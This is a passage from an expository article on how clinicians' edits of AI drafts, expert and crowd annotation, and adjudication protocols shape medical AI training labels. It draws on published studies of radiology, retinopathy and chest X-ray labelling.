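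Reviewers then checked 800 reports, half from before the system's introduction, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no difference in accuracy or omissions. The radiologists rarely issued later corrections, doing so for 17 reports written with the drafts and 16 written without. This is good evidence that drafts needn't make reports worse when specialists edit them as part of their normal work. It is weaker evidence about small or rare harms, because the reviewers agreed only moderately with one another. Huang and colleagues also compared reports from before and after the radiologists began using the drafts, rather than assigning the drafts at random.

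Less experienced radiologists may benefit more from AI drafts. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compared junior radiologists who edited AI drafts with others who wrote their own reports on the same patients. The edited drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 vs. 4.12).

People's editing can also change as they use a system. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists worked through 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Their time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the researchers took the rise as a sign of growing confidence in the AI. Unless the later batches were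 easier, the drafts had not improved. The radiologists may have learned that some of their early edits were unnecessary, or they may have become less careful.

### A chatbot whose text doctors could not edit

In some settings, reading an AI's text has no detectable effect on what doctors write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a referral report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists read each report for about 15 seconds, and their consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own.

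To check for the kind of influence Chen and colleagues had reported, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a specialist's notes came from a patient who had used the chatbot. With 576 notes from chatbot users and 300 from other patients, it did no better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ detectably in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

The main difference from editing is that the specialists wrote their own notes after meeting the patient, so nothing from the chatbot's report entered the notes unless they wrote it down. A sentence in a draft reply, by contrast, stays there unless someone removes it. The researchers showed the specialists the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. The specialists could also talk to the patient, who could contradict the report.

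The classifier could still have missed a real influence because it compared whole groups of notes. Suppose a specialist would have diagnosed one patient with acid reflux and another with gastritis, but the chatbot suggests the reverse and the specialist follows it. The notes still contain one case of each, so the group looks the same. Where a specialist had recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. The specialists may have followed the chatbot, or both may have been right. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have generated reports for some patients and hidden them from the specialists. Roughly a quarter or more of the cases also had no comparison because notes were missing.

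### How an edit becomes training data

Suppose a patient asks what to take for a sore knee, and the AI drafts a reply that recommends two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol "up to six times a day". The doctor corrects this to four times a day, the safe maximum for most adults. The reply should also warn that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol, so that the patient doesn't take a double dose by accident, but the draft omits this warning and the doctor doesn't think to add it.

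A developer can use the corrected reply as a target to imitate. The model reads the patient's message and predicts the doctor's final text one word at a time, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(end of reply)]

Each p is the probability the model gives the next word in the target, based on the patient's message and the words so far. When the target has "four", training raises the probability of "four" and lowers that of "six". The last term matters just as much, because the doctor overlooked the warning and the target ends without one. Training therefore makes the model more likely to stop at that point, as though leaving out the warning were correct.

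The developer can instead use both versions as a pair, with the edited reply marked as better than the original. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of edited reply − gain of original reply])

The gain of a reply is how far training has raised its log-probability above the starting model's. The constant β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference in gain, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the edited reply over the original. The words before the correction are identical in both versions, so they cancel out, and the words after it nearly cancel. The remaining difference is mostly the preference for "four" over "six". Neither version contains the warning, so the pair carries almost no information about it.

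| What the doctor did | Model imitates the final reply | Model learns from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the dose | Learns "four" | Learns to prefer "four" to "six" |
| Overlooked the missing warning | Learns to finish without it | Learns almost nothing about it |
| Left a whole draft untouched | Learns to repeat the draft | Has no pair to learn from |

When doctors shorten drafts, they can make a model trained on their edits omit warnings more often. Suppose that 30 of 100 drafts about paracetamol contain the warning. Doctors add it to seven of the other 70 and cut it from ten of the 30, to keep the reply short and not because they think the warning is wrong. The finished replies contain 27 warnings, so a model that imitates them will give the warning slightly less often than before. Preference training has 17 pairs in which only one version has the warning, and ten of them favour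 the version without it.

Two doctors can also fix the same mistake in ways that teach a model different things. One of the cataract drafts assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. One surgeon changed this to explain that some steps do use needles, which gives a model the right fact. Another told the model to delete the sentence, which teaches it only to avoid the subject.

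Two experiments with imitation training suggest that models learn to leave out what their training text leaves out, although both used text that people had written or spoken themselves, not edited drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues trained three models on 144,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. Before training, 18% of the models' drafts included a backup plan, such as whom to call if symptoms got worse. After training, only 2% did, compared with 22% of the clinicians' replies in the test sets. The comparison is a little unfair, because paid clinicians wrote some of those test replies using a list of recommended themes. The clinicians behind the training data were answering real messages during a working day and may well have offered fewer backup plans, in which case the models learned the omission from their replies.

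Tao and colleagues saw similar failures when they trained a version of their chatbot on transcripts of 515 primary-care consultations. In 300 simulated cases, it failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 90 and a needed test in 118. Some of these gaps may come from the transcripts, since a doctor can order a test without mentioning it aloud.

Preference training can restore elements that imitation training loses if the preference pairs contain them. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on pairs that AI agents had created around the recommended themes, backup plans appeared in 25% of drafts. But pairs from clinicians' edits would contain a backup plan only where the model had written one or a clinician had remembered to add it.

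### What an untouched draft can mean

The log records an untouched draft the same way whether the clinician read it carefully and found nothing to improve or, like the surgeon who kept "one week", would have written something else himself. Developers can easily treat these drafts as successes and train the model to produce more like them. The model would then learn the one-week advice as though a surgeon had recommended it.

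A clinician may also not have read the draft properly. Time records can help to detect this, but they are hard to interpret. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that the median time for a normal chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds when radiologists started from AI drafts. They may have examined the image, seen nothing wrong and saved only the typing time, even though 12 seconds seems too short to examine an image and check a report. In another set of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists averaged 13.1 seconds on the normal ones without AI. A time of two seconds would be stronger evidence that a radiologist hadn't read the draft properly, but even a long time can't show whether the radiologist thought the draft was good or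 only good enough.

Edits are also ambiguous, because they may reflect the editor's preferences rather than correct an error. The cataract surgeons changed prices from dollars to rupees and cut polite closing lines, neither of which corrected a medical error. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), readers compared trainees' draft reports with the versions senior radiologists had finalised, and dismissed some of the differences as "stylistic". A model trained on such edits may learn one doctor's style preferences as well as medical knowledge.

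A draft that nobody used may not have been rejected. Clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Counting every unused draft as a bad one would therefore penalise the model for messages that clinicians never answered.

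## What annotator expertise adds, and where it runs out

A clinician's edit improves a model only if the clinician's judgment was better than the system's. Developers usually try to ensure this by hiring specialists, who are scarce and expensive. But expertise consists of several skills, and many labels need only one or two of them. To grade an eye photograph, for example, a person has to notice a faint red dot, know which grade a single microaneurysm warrants, distinguish microaneurysms from small bleeds consistently, and recognise when a photograph is too blurred to grade.

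### Which labels need which skills

Annotators can find it harder to notice an object than to identify it. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*, volunteers and experts marked cranes, geese and ducks in aerial photographs. Their marks matched in position 81% of the time, and where they matched, the two groups agreed on the type of bird in 99.4% of cases. The volunteers could evidently tell the types apart. Some of the mismatches may only reflect loosely drawn boxes, but others are probably birds that one group saw and the other missed.

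Medical experts also disagree mainly about what is visible. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts reviewed chest X-rays from two large public collections. In 40 of their 47 disagreements, one expert saw the disease named in the collection's label, and the other found nothing or could not make it out. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, which software had extracted from written reports.

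Poor images make the problem worse for untrained people. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) describes a project in which crowdworkers labelled damage in aerial images and a committee then reviewed their labels. The committee revised 25% of the labels on images from crewed aircraft and 37% of those on satellite images, which show less detail. The true error rates may be higher, because starting from the crowd's labels can anchor the committee too.

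A project can write down its category rules, which makes them easier to teach, but judging borderline cases consistently is much harder, even for specialists. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), three dermatologists with more than five years' experience looked for faults in an image collection. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.91 on whether two images were near-duplicates, but only 0.42 on whether an image's existing label was wrong. Because the same three people made both judgements, the difference comes from the question rather than their training.

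Graders also need a way to record doubt. In the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed labels that a language model had extracted from reports, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". The instructions were to choose "Agree Mostly" for plausible labels, even if the finding was faint or open to interpretation. This option captures some doubt that a yes-or-no question would miss, but choosing it could also mean that one label in the list was slightly off.

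| Label | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Whether two images are near-copies | Careful comparison, which most people can do |
| The type of a clearly visible object | Knowledge of the category rules, often after brief training |
| A faint sign on a scan | A trained eye and a good image |
| A grade near a boundary | Consistent judgement, which specialists often lack as a group |
| An unreadable or ambiguous case | Awareness of one's own limits, and a way to record doubt |

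### Training the same model on different people's labels

Training the same model on each grader's labels and comparing the results is a more direct test of how much the graders' differences matter to a model than measuring their agreement, which doesn't show this. Benger, Wood and colleagues ran this test in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* (2023), using a program that sorts written reports on brain scans. The sorted reports can then supply labels for training a second model on the scans themselves.

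They scored the program by F1, which combines precision, the share of reports it calls abnormal that really are, with recall, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program scored 0.90 when trained on a neuroradiologist's labels and 0.76 when trained on a neurologist's. The paper's chart compares the two versions at a setting where each finds 90% of abnormal reports. If the scores refer to that setting, then for every 90 abnormal reports found, the version trained on the neuroradiologist's labels would raise 10 false alarms (90% precision) and the version trained on the neurologist's would raise about 47 (about 66% precision).

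The neurologist had ten years' clinical experience involving brain MRI and six months of preparation for the task. But the task was to read radiologists' reports, and radiologists can describe a tiny bleed as "SWI signal drop out" without using the word "bleed". Benger and colleagues suggest that such wording misleads people outside the specialty. If so, the neurologist lacked the vocabulary, and a glossary might have prevented some of the errors. The result is weak evidence of how well neurologists label the scans themselves.

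A junior radiologist with three years of training labelled reports by sorting findings into 12 categories. The program's F1 was 0.71 with these labels. Benger and colleagues report this as a drop in performance, but the score isn't comparable with the 0.90 for separating normal from abnormal reports, which is an easier task.

Both comparisons used one labeller of each type, so the results may partly reflect individual ability. The test labels also came from neuroradiologists, which favoured a program that had learned a neuroradiologist's labelling habits. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is large enough to take seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the gap between the two professions.

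Neuroradiologists who labelled scans from the written reports also missed findings. When specialists checked the scans, they found that the report-based labels had captured 97.9% of masses but only 69.2% of haemorrhages and 70.0% of cases of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Radiologists often leave out findings that have no bearing on the doctor's question, such as one or two old, tiny bleeds in an ageing brain, and even an expert cannot recover these from the report alone.

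### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Labels from specialists at the same level can also produce quite different models. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from an outside database.

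The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed no more than expected by chance. A hospital's system could therefore give very different assessments depending on which consultant's ratings it was trained on.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from training on only 60 cases spread over five categories. Changing a few labels in a set that small can change a model a great deal, so the models may exaggerate how much the consultants differed. But the consultants' own ratings differed too. One put 3% of cases in the middle category and 10% in the most severe, while another put 37% in the middle and 2% in the most severe. Models could learn either person's ratings fairly well, which suggests that both consultants applied consistent rules. But the rules were different, and the resulting models agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.27. The consultants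 would need a shared definition of where E begins, which more experience wouldn't give them.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested a remedy. They first measured how well a model could reproduce each consultant's ratings, then took a majority vote among only the consultants whose ratings were easiest to learn. A model trained on this vote scored an F1 of 0.438 on the outside cases, compared with 0.254 for one trained on the majority vote of all 11.

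This evidence is weaker than it looks. Half the outside cases were patients within an hour of leaving intensive care alive, and half were patients within an hour of dying there. The researchers counted only A as correct for those who left and only E for those who died. A model that rated every patient A would have scored 0.5, better than either vote. The test therefore rewarded models that used the extreme categories, and the selected consultants may just have used them more. When the researchers added readings from earlier hours and accepted milder ratings, selecting consultants helped only slightly. How easily a model learns a consultant's ratings is also an imperfect guide to their quality, because the easiest consultant to imitate would be one who gave every patient the same rating.

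### What a crowd can do

If specialists disagree this much, many cheap opinions might be better than one expensive one. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from images of white blood cells. Participants had to spot blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The researchers had some background information on 85 participants, of whom 32 were medical students and three were doctors.

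One group answered yes or no, and individuals were right about 70% of the time. If five such people made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, and with around 60 people it would almost never be wrong. The actual figures were 79% with five votes and 88% with all the votes, an average of 62 per image. The votes fell short because people shared a tendency to mistake other cells for blasts. The full vote was right on 98% of blasts but only 78% of other cells, and adding more people with the same tendency would not have fixed this.

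Another group gave a probability that each cell was a blast. The researchers then corrected each person's probabilities, using images with known answers:

log-odds of corrected answer = α × log-odds of stated answer + β

The log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]. An α between 0 and 1 pulls an overconfident person's answers towards 50%. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 80% becomes 67%. A negative β corrects a tendency to see blasts too often. These corrections hardly changed how often individuals were right, but they gave overconfident people less influence on the pooled answer.

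The researchers also trained an image classifier on each set of pooled labels and tested it on images that it hadn't seen:

| Answers per image | Accuracy of yes-or-no vote | Model trained on vote | Accuracy of corrected probabilities | Model trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.8% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 89.5% |
| 9 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| All | 88.2% | 89.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

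When each image had five or nine answers, the models were more accurate than the labels they were trained on, because scattered mistakes contain no pattern to learn. Cheap labels are therefore much more attractive for training than for testing.

The 96.7% is impressive, but it doesn't show that a crowd can replace specialists on hard cases. Three specialists had classified every image beforehand, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed, which removed the cases where a specialist's judgement would have been most in doubt. Specialists also had to supply the known answers used for the corrections, though about ten per participant gave nearly all of the benefit. The best result took an average of 52 answers per image, while Epping and colleagues say real projects rarely collect more than ten. One of the researchers works for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

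Crowdworkers may be enough for simpler distinctions. In *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* (2025), non-experts sorted red blood cells from patients with sickle cell disease into circular, elongated and other shapes. When the workers strongly agreed, their labels very rarely differed from the experts'. A project could accept those labels and pay specialists to examine only the rest. This works less well when a crowd shares a bias, as with the blasts.

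### How studies describe their graders

Anyone who wants to judge a medical AI system's test results needs to know who labelled the test cases. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the published evidence for 36 approved systems that analyse eye images. The studies had used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy:

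| Number of graders | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

For 84% of the datasets, the studies gave some information about the graders, usually their profession. But many called them only "trained graders" or "experts", without reporting their years of experience or familiarity with the task. A "trained grader" could have graded retinal photographs daily for ten years or just finished a course.

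Some of the studies with one grader sought a second opinion only where the grader and the AI disagreed. This favours the AI. A second opinion can show that the AI was right and the grader was wrong, but nobody re-examines a photograph that both got wrong, so the AI's mistake counts as a correct answer.

The chest X-ray dataset with the "Agree Mostly" option is much better documented. It lists the experience of all 17 radiologists, which ranged from two to 26 years, and each had specialist training in chest imaging. But years of practice are an indirect measure of skill. The Glasgow consultants were all highly experienced and still rated patients by different rules. A grader's score on cases with known answers would be more informative, and labelling apps such as DiagnosUs already collect it routinely.

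### When the system is better than its reviewers

Expert review relies on the expert knowing more than the system, which is no longer true for some written clinical tasks. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI released in April 2026, with 525 cases covering medical consultations, documentation and research questions. Doctors from the relevant specialties wrote answers to the cases, with unlimited time and access to the web. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the doctors scored 43.7 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 in its basic form and 59.0 in a version built for clinicians.

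OpenAI built the test, selected the cases and ran its own models on it, which is a good reason for caution. But the selection probably put its models at a disadvantage relative to the doctors they were compared with. OpenAI oversampled cases that were difficult for its recent models, to about 3.5 times their natural rate, and about a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to make the models fail.

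The scoring is a more serious concern. Physicians wrote a checklist for each case, and an answer earns points for meeting its items. A doctor who makes the right decision and explains it in two sentences can score lower than a model that covers every item, although the scoring adjusts for length. The result shows that the system writes more complete answers by physicians' own criteria, but not that patients would do better.

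Another OpenAI evaluation, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), did not use checklists. A panel of physicians compared answers from doctors and models across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the doctors' on every criterion. This is again OpenAI's own study, but together the two results make it hard to assume that a typical doctor's edit will improve a current model's answer.

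Two years ago, it was safer to assume that experts could improve a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes an earlier OpenAI test in which doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models. By April 2025, unedited answers from newer models were outscoring doctors.

Disputed answers are easier to settle in physics, because experts can redo the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems for which leading physicists had supplied answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong, but when the physicists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

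Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used physics tests and find the source of each apparent model error. Of 308 errors, 194 lay in the question or the reference answer, 95 in the grading and only 19 in the model's physics. Correcting the models to match the answer key would have done far more harm than good.

Medical labels seldom allow such a check. If a radiologist and a model disagree about a faint shadow, there may be no calculation to redo, and the radiologist's answer usually becomes the label. A model that is more accurate than the radiologist will therefore score lower than it should.

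### What a weaker expert's correction is worth

The earlier formula for reviewed labels compared review with labelling from scratch. It can also show when review is worse than leaving the system's output alone. Reviewers remove a share e × (1 − u) of errors and add a share (1 − e) × o. They therefore do more harm than good when

e < o / (1 − u + o)

With the earlier hypothetical reviewers, who accept 40% of wrong suggestions and spoil 2% of right ones, the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. For every 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

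| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but about three-quarters of their changes are improvements when the system is wrong 10% of the time, compared with fewer than a quarter when it is wrong 1% of the time. In practice, reviewers who trusted a better system more would change fewer labels, both correct and incorrect ones. Experienced clinicians resist wrong suggestions better than novices do, but this only helps if they can also leave correct suggestions alone.

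An expert with weaker judgement than the system can still make valuable corrections by using information the system lacks. For example, a doctor may know that the local pharmacy has run out of a drug, or that the patient had a blood test yesterday that isn't in the record yet. General knowledge of local health care is a less reliable advantage, because OpenAI's panel found that the doctors failed to adapt their answers to the local setting more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

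A doctor can also improve on a model's recommendation by knowing the patient's preferences. Suppose a patient who drives for a living would rather put up with some pain than take a tablet that causes drowsiness. A doctor who has talked to the patient can change the recommendation, even if the model has far more knowledge of painkillers. But the doctor's advantage lasts only as long as the doctor has information that the model lacks. The model could get that information by asking the patient, and the panel judged that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than doctors to neglect necessary questions.

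*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project, ran OpenAI's clinical test on newer models from several companies. The ten highest-ranked models all scored lower on clinical decisions than on communication with patients, and they tended to do worse on treatment planning than on diagnosis. Treatment decisions are therefore a sensible place for reviewers to look for errors, though doctors may also find these decisions harder.

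Strong systems also make occasional mistakes that take little expertise to catch. On one physics problem in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but in all four attempts the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. A reader who could not derive the numbers could still catch this by comparing the answer with the question. On another problem, the model concluded in all four attempts that a material was superconducting, overlooking a special case, allowed by the question, in which the material's electrons cannot move between sites. Only someone who knew the physics would have thought to check that case.

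## How several graders' opinions become one label

Turning experts' conflicting opinions about a case into one label requires a rule, and the choice of rule can change the label even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose three graders look at a retinal photograph with one faint red dot. Anna and Ben think the dot is a microaneurysm and grade the photograph "mild", while Carla thinks it is a small bleed and grades the photograph "moderate".

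| Protocol | What happens | Label for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Single grader | One person's answer stands | Mild from Anna or Ben, moderate from Carla |
| Majority vote | Three or more people grade separately, and the most common answer wins | Mild |
| Arbitration | Two people grade separately, and a senior colleague decides if they differ | Mild if Anna and Ben are the two, otherwise the senior's choice |
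| Positive if anyone says so | One report of disease is enough | Moderate |
| Live adjudication | The graders discuss the photograph until they agree | Whatever they agree on |
| Anonymous adjudication in rounds | The graders take turns to re-examine the photograph and read each other's unsigned comments | Whatever they agree on, or a vote if the rounds run out |

Ong and colleagues found that tests of eye-imaging software used many of these methods, with no common practice.

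### Votes and arbitration

Using a single grader costs the least, but every mistake that grader makes goes into the labels. A majority vote among several graders removes many mistakes, but the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* describes 1,018 images that a trainee surgeon, an experienced surgeon and a medical graduate student each labelled separately. All three agreed on 47.2% of the images, and a two-to-one vote decided 52.7%. The trainee and the student could outvote the experienced surgeon.

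Arbitration takes less expert time than a three-way vote when disagreements are rare, because the third expert sees only the disputed cases. In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer*, Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020) had one pathologist search tumour slides for dividing cells and for other cells that resemble them. A second pathologist then labelled each marked cell without seeing the first one's label. They disagreed on 1,268 of 39,868 cells, or about 3%. The team settled these disagreements in two ways, first by having the two pathologists agree on a label and later by having a third pathologist decide. The choice between the two methods could therefore change only a small part of the dataset.

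Neither method could recover a cell that the first pathologist had overlooked, because the second never saw it. When the researchers used a model to search for missed cells and asked the experts to judge what it found, the number of cells labeled as dividing rose by 6%. Arbitration can't catch something that both graders miss, because it only resolves disagreements.

In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) compared single readers, arbitration and majority votes by repeating each method with photographs of 129 eyes. Their readers had more than ten years' experience and used a 12-step scale. Weighted kappa between repetitions was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for majority votes. But majority voting left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods. If those were the difficult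 eyes, majority voting may have scored highest partly because the remaining eyes were easier to agree on. Domalpally and colleagues recommend arbitration, which loses fewer cases.

### What retina specialists found by talking

Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion among the same graders. Three retina specialists first graded the test photographs separately. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade.

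In the final grades, 210 of the 1,813 usable photographs showed moderate-or-worse disease. Individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of these cases, and their majority vote found 88.1%. The vote did better than even the best specialist because the three did not all miss the same cases. The specialists identified the remaining 25 cases only in discussion, and the majority had called the eye healthy in 22 of them. The final grade differed from the majority's on 113 photographs and was higher on 97 of them and lower on 16.

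The same three specialists supplied both sets of grades, so these figures measure how far they moved from their first opinions, and only indirectly how often those opinions were wrong. Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists who weren't on the panel grade the photographs. Individually, they found between 74.9% and 76.4% of the cases the panel had identified, while their majority vote found 83.8% and so missed about one in six.

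A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote and the panel differed, and gave a likely reason for each. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, artefacts such as dust for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and bleeds for 16%. Voting works badly on such cases because several graders can make the same mistake. A very faint dot is hard for every grader to see, and a speck of dust on a lens can appear in many photographs and mislead several graders each time.

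Discussion can also reveal that graders are following different rules. To judge swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had looked for fatty deposits within two disc widths of the centre, while the protocol for the test set specified one, so a vote would have combined answers to two different questions. The panel also found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and agreed on more precise boundaries. Afterwards, all three said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice. A competent doctor who has never seen the panel's boundaries may therefore score worse against its labels than they deserve.

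### Better labels, sharper images or a better model?

Adjudicating all 1.6 million training photographs would have been far too expensive. Krause and colleagues instead adjudicated 3,737 other photographs, about 0.2% of the number used for training. They tuned the image resolution, network design and other settings by comparing versions of the model on these photographs.

In the abstract, the researchers write that this small set "allows substantial improvements in algorithm performance". The table shows how well three versions detected moderate-or-worse disease, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diseased photograph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

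| Version of the model | AUC against the specialists' majority vote | AUC against their adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model with all changes | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The score against the adjudicated grades rose by 0.044. Sharper images, 779 pixels across instead of 299, account for 0.018 of that increase. The other 0.026 came from several changes made together, including more training photographs, a newer network design and training on all five grades instead of a yes-or-no answer. The researchers didn't build a comparison model tuned on ordinary majority-vote labels, so how much the adjudicated labels contributed is unknown. They suggest studying the effect of training with adjudicated grades in future work.

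There is better evidence that adjudicated labels help developers recognise an improvement. When the task was to detect mild-or-worse disease, higher-resolution images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades, but by only about 1% against the majority vote. A microaneurysm can occupy a single pixel or less in the lower-resolution images and about seven in the higher-resolution ones. A model that detects microaneurysms will be marked wrong wherever the majority missed them and called the eye healthy. A team with only majority-vote labels might have decided that higher-resolution images weren't worth the extra computation.

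This advantage doesn't extend to every task. For moderate-or-worse disease, the table shows a larger gain from sharper images when measured against the majority vote (0.026) than against the adjudicated grades (0.018). Adjudication seems most useful for tuning when the label depends on a sign that most graders miss.

### Six findings on chest X-rays

Agreement within one panel can't show whether another panel would reach the same labels. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) therefore divided nine radiologists into two groups that had no contact with each other. For each of 1,100 chest X-rays, three radiologists from each group recorded which of six findings were present.

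Each panel then discussed its disagreements on a website for up to two rounds. In each round, the three readers looked at the image again in random order, recorded an answer and left anonymous comments for the others. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements, and a vote decided the rest.

The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to show how closely the two groups agreed when the researchers compared one reader from each group, and when they combined each panel's answers in one of three ways.

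| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if anyone says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

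Majority voting improved on single readers for all six findings, but no protocol was best for all of them. Duggan and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of mistake readers make.

Fractures are hard to spot but easy to confirm. A reader may overlook a thin crack in a rib but accept it at once when a colleague points it out. In the first panel, every disputed fracture ended up labeled "present". Suppose each reader finds 60% of fractures and wrongly reports one on 1% of healthy films, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three readers then finds about 65% of fractures. Accepting a fracture if any of the three reports it finds 94%, but raises the false-alarm rate from nearly zero to about 3%.

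For oedema, readers usually see the same faint markings but disagree on whether they are severe enough to count. If each reader reports oedema on 15% of healthy films, the "anyone says so" rule raises the false-alarm rate to 39%, because the most easily alarmed reader always sets the threshold. Discussion lets readers compare thresholds, and in the first panel it reduced the number of films labelled positive for oedema but increased the number for every other finding. Agreement between the panels rose from 0.30 to 0.44 but remained poor. A written definition of the required severity might help more, and Duggan and colleagues recommend clear definitions for such findings.

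Nodules on chest X-rays are easy to miss, and readers who see a spot may disagree on whether it is real and what it is. A CT scan could often settle the question, but discussion adds no information to the X-ray. Agreement on nodules fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after discussion. The scoring may explain some of this, because readers could also answer "hedge" for nodules, and the researchers counted that as "present". The second panel hedged more often on doubtful nodules that the first would have called absent.

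Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check against, so even when the two panels agreed, both could have missed the same fractures. Agreement between panels that never communicated is still more informative than agreement within a panel, because discussion increases agreement within a panel whether or not it makes the readers more accurate. On one film with a possible collapsed lung, each panel resolved its disagreement through discussion, but the two panels reached opposite answers.

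### Persuasion and anonymity

People can change their answers in a discussion because of the evidence or because of who is speaking. In one of the chest X-ray cases, two readers thought the heart was a normal size. The third convinced them otherwise by measuring its width against that of the chest. But a trainee may also defer to a professor who has measured nothing, and that change of answer would look the same in the record.

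In the retinopathy results, one specialist's first grades had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final grades, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for the other two. That specialist may have been the most accurate or the most persuasive. The grades alone can't show which, though a recording of the live sessions might help.

Anonymity removes some of this pressure. A reader who sees an unsigned comment can't defer to its author's rank, and a written exchange gives no advantage to whoever talks loudest. Duggan and colleagues chose this design because one dominant member can sway a panel whose members differ in experience. They also randomized the order of the readers so that the same person didn't always go first.

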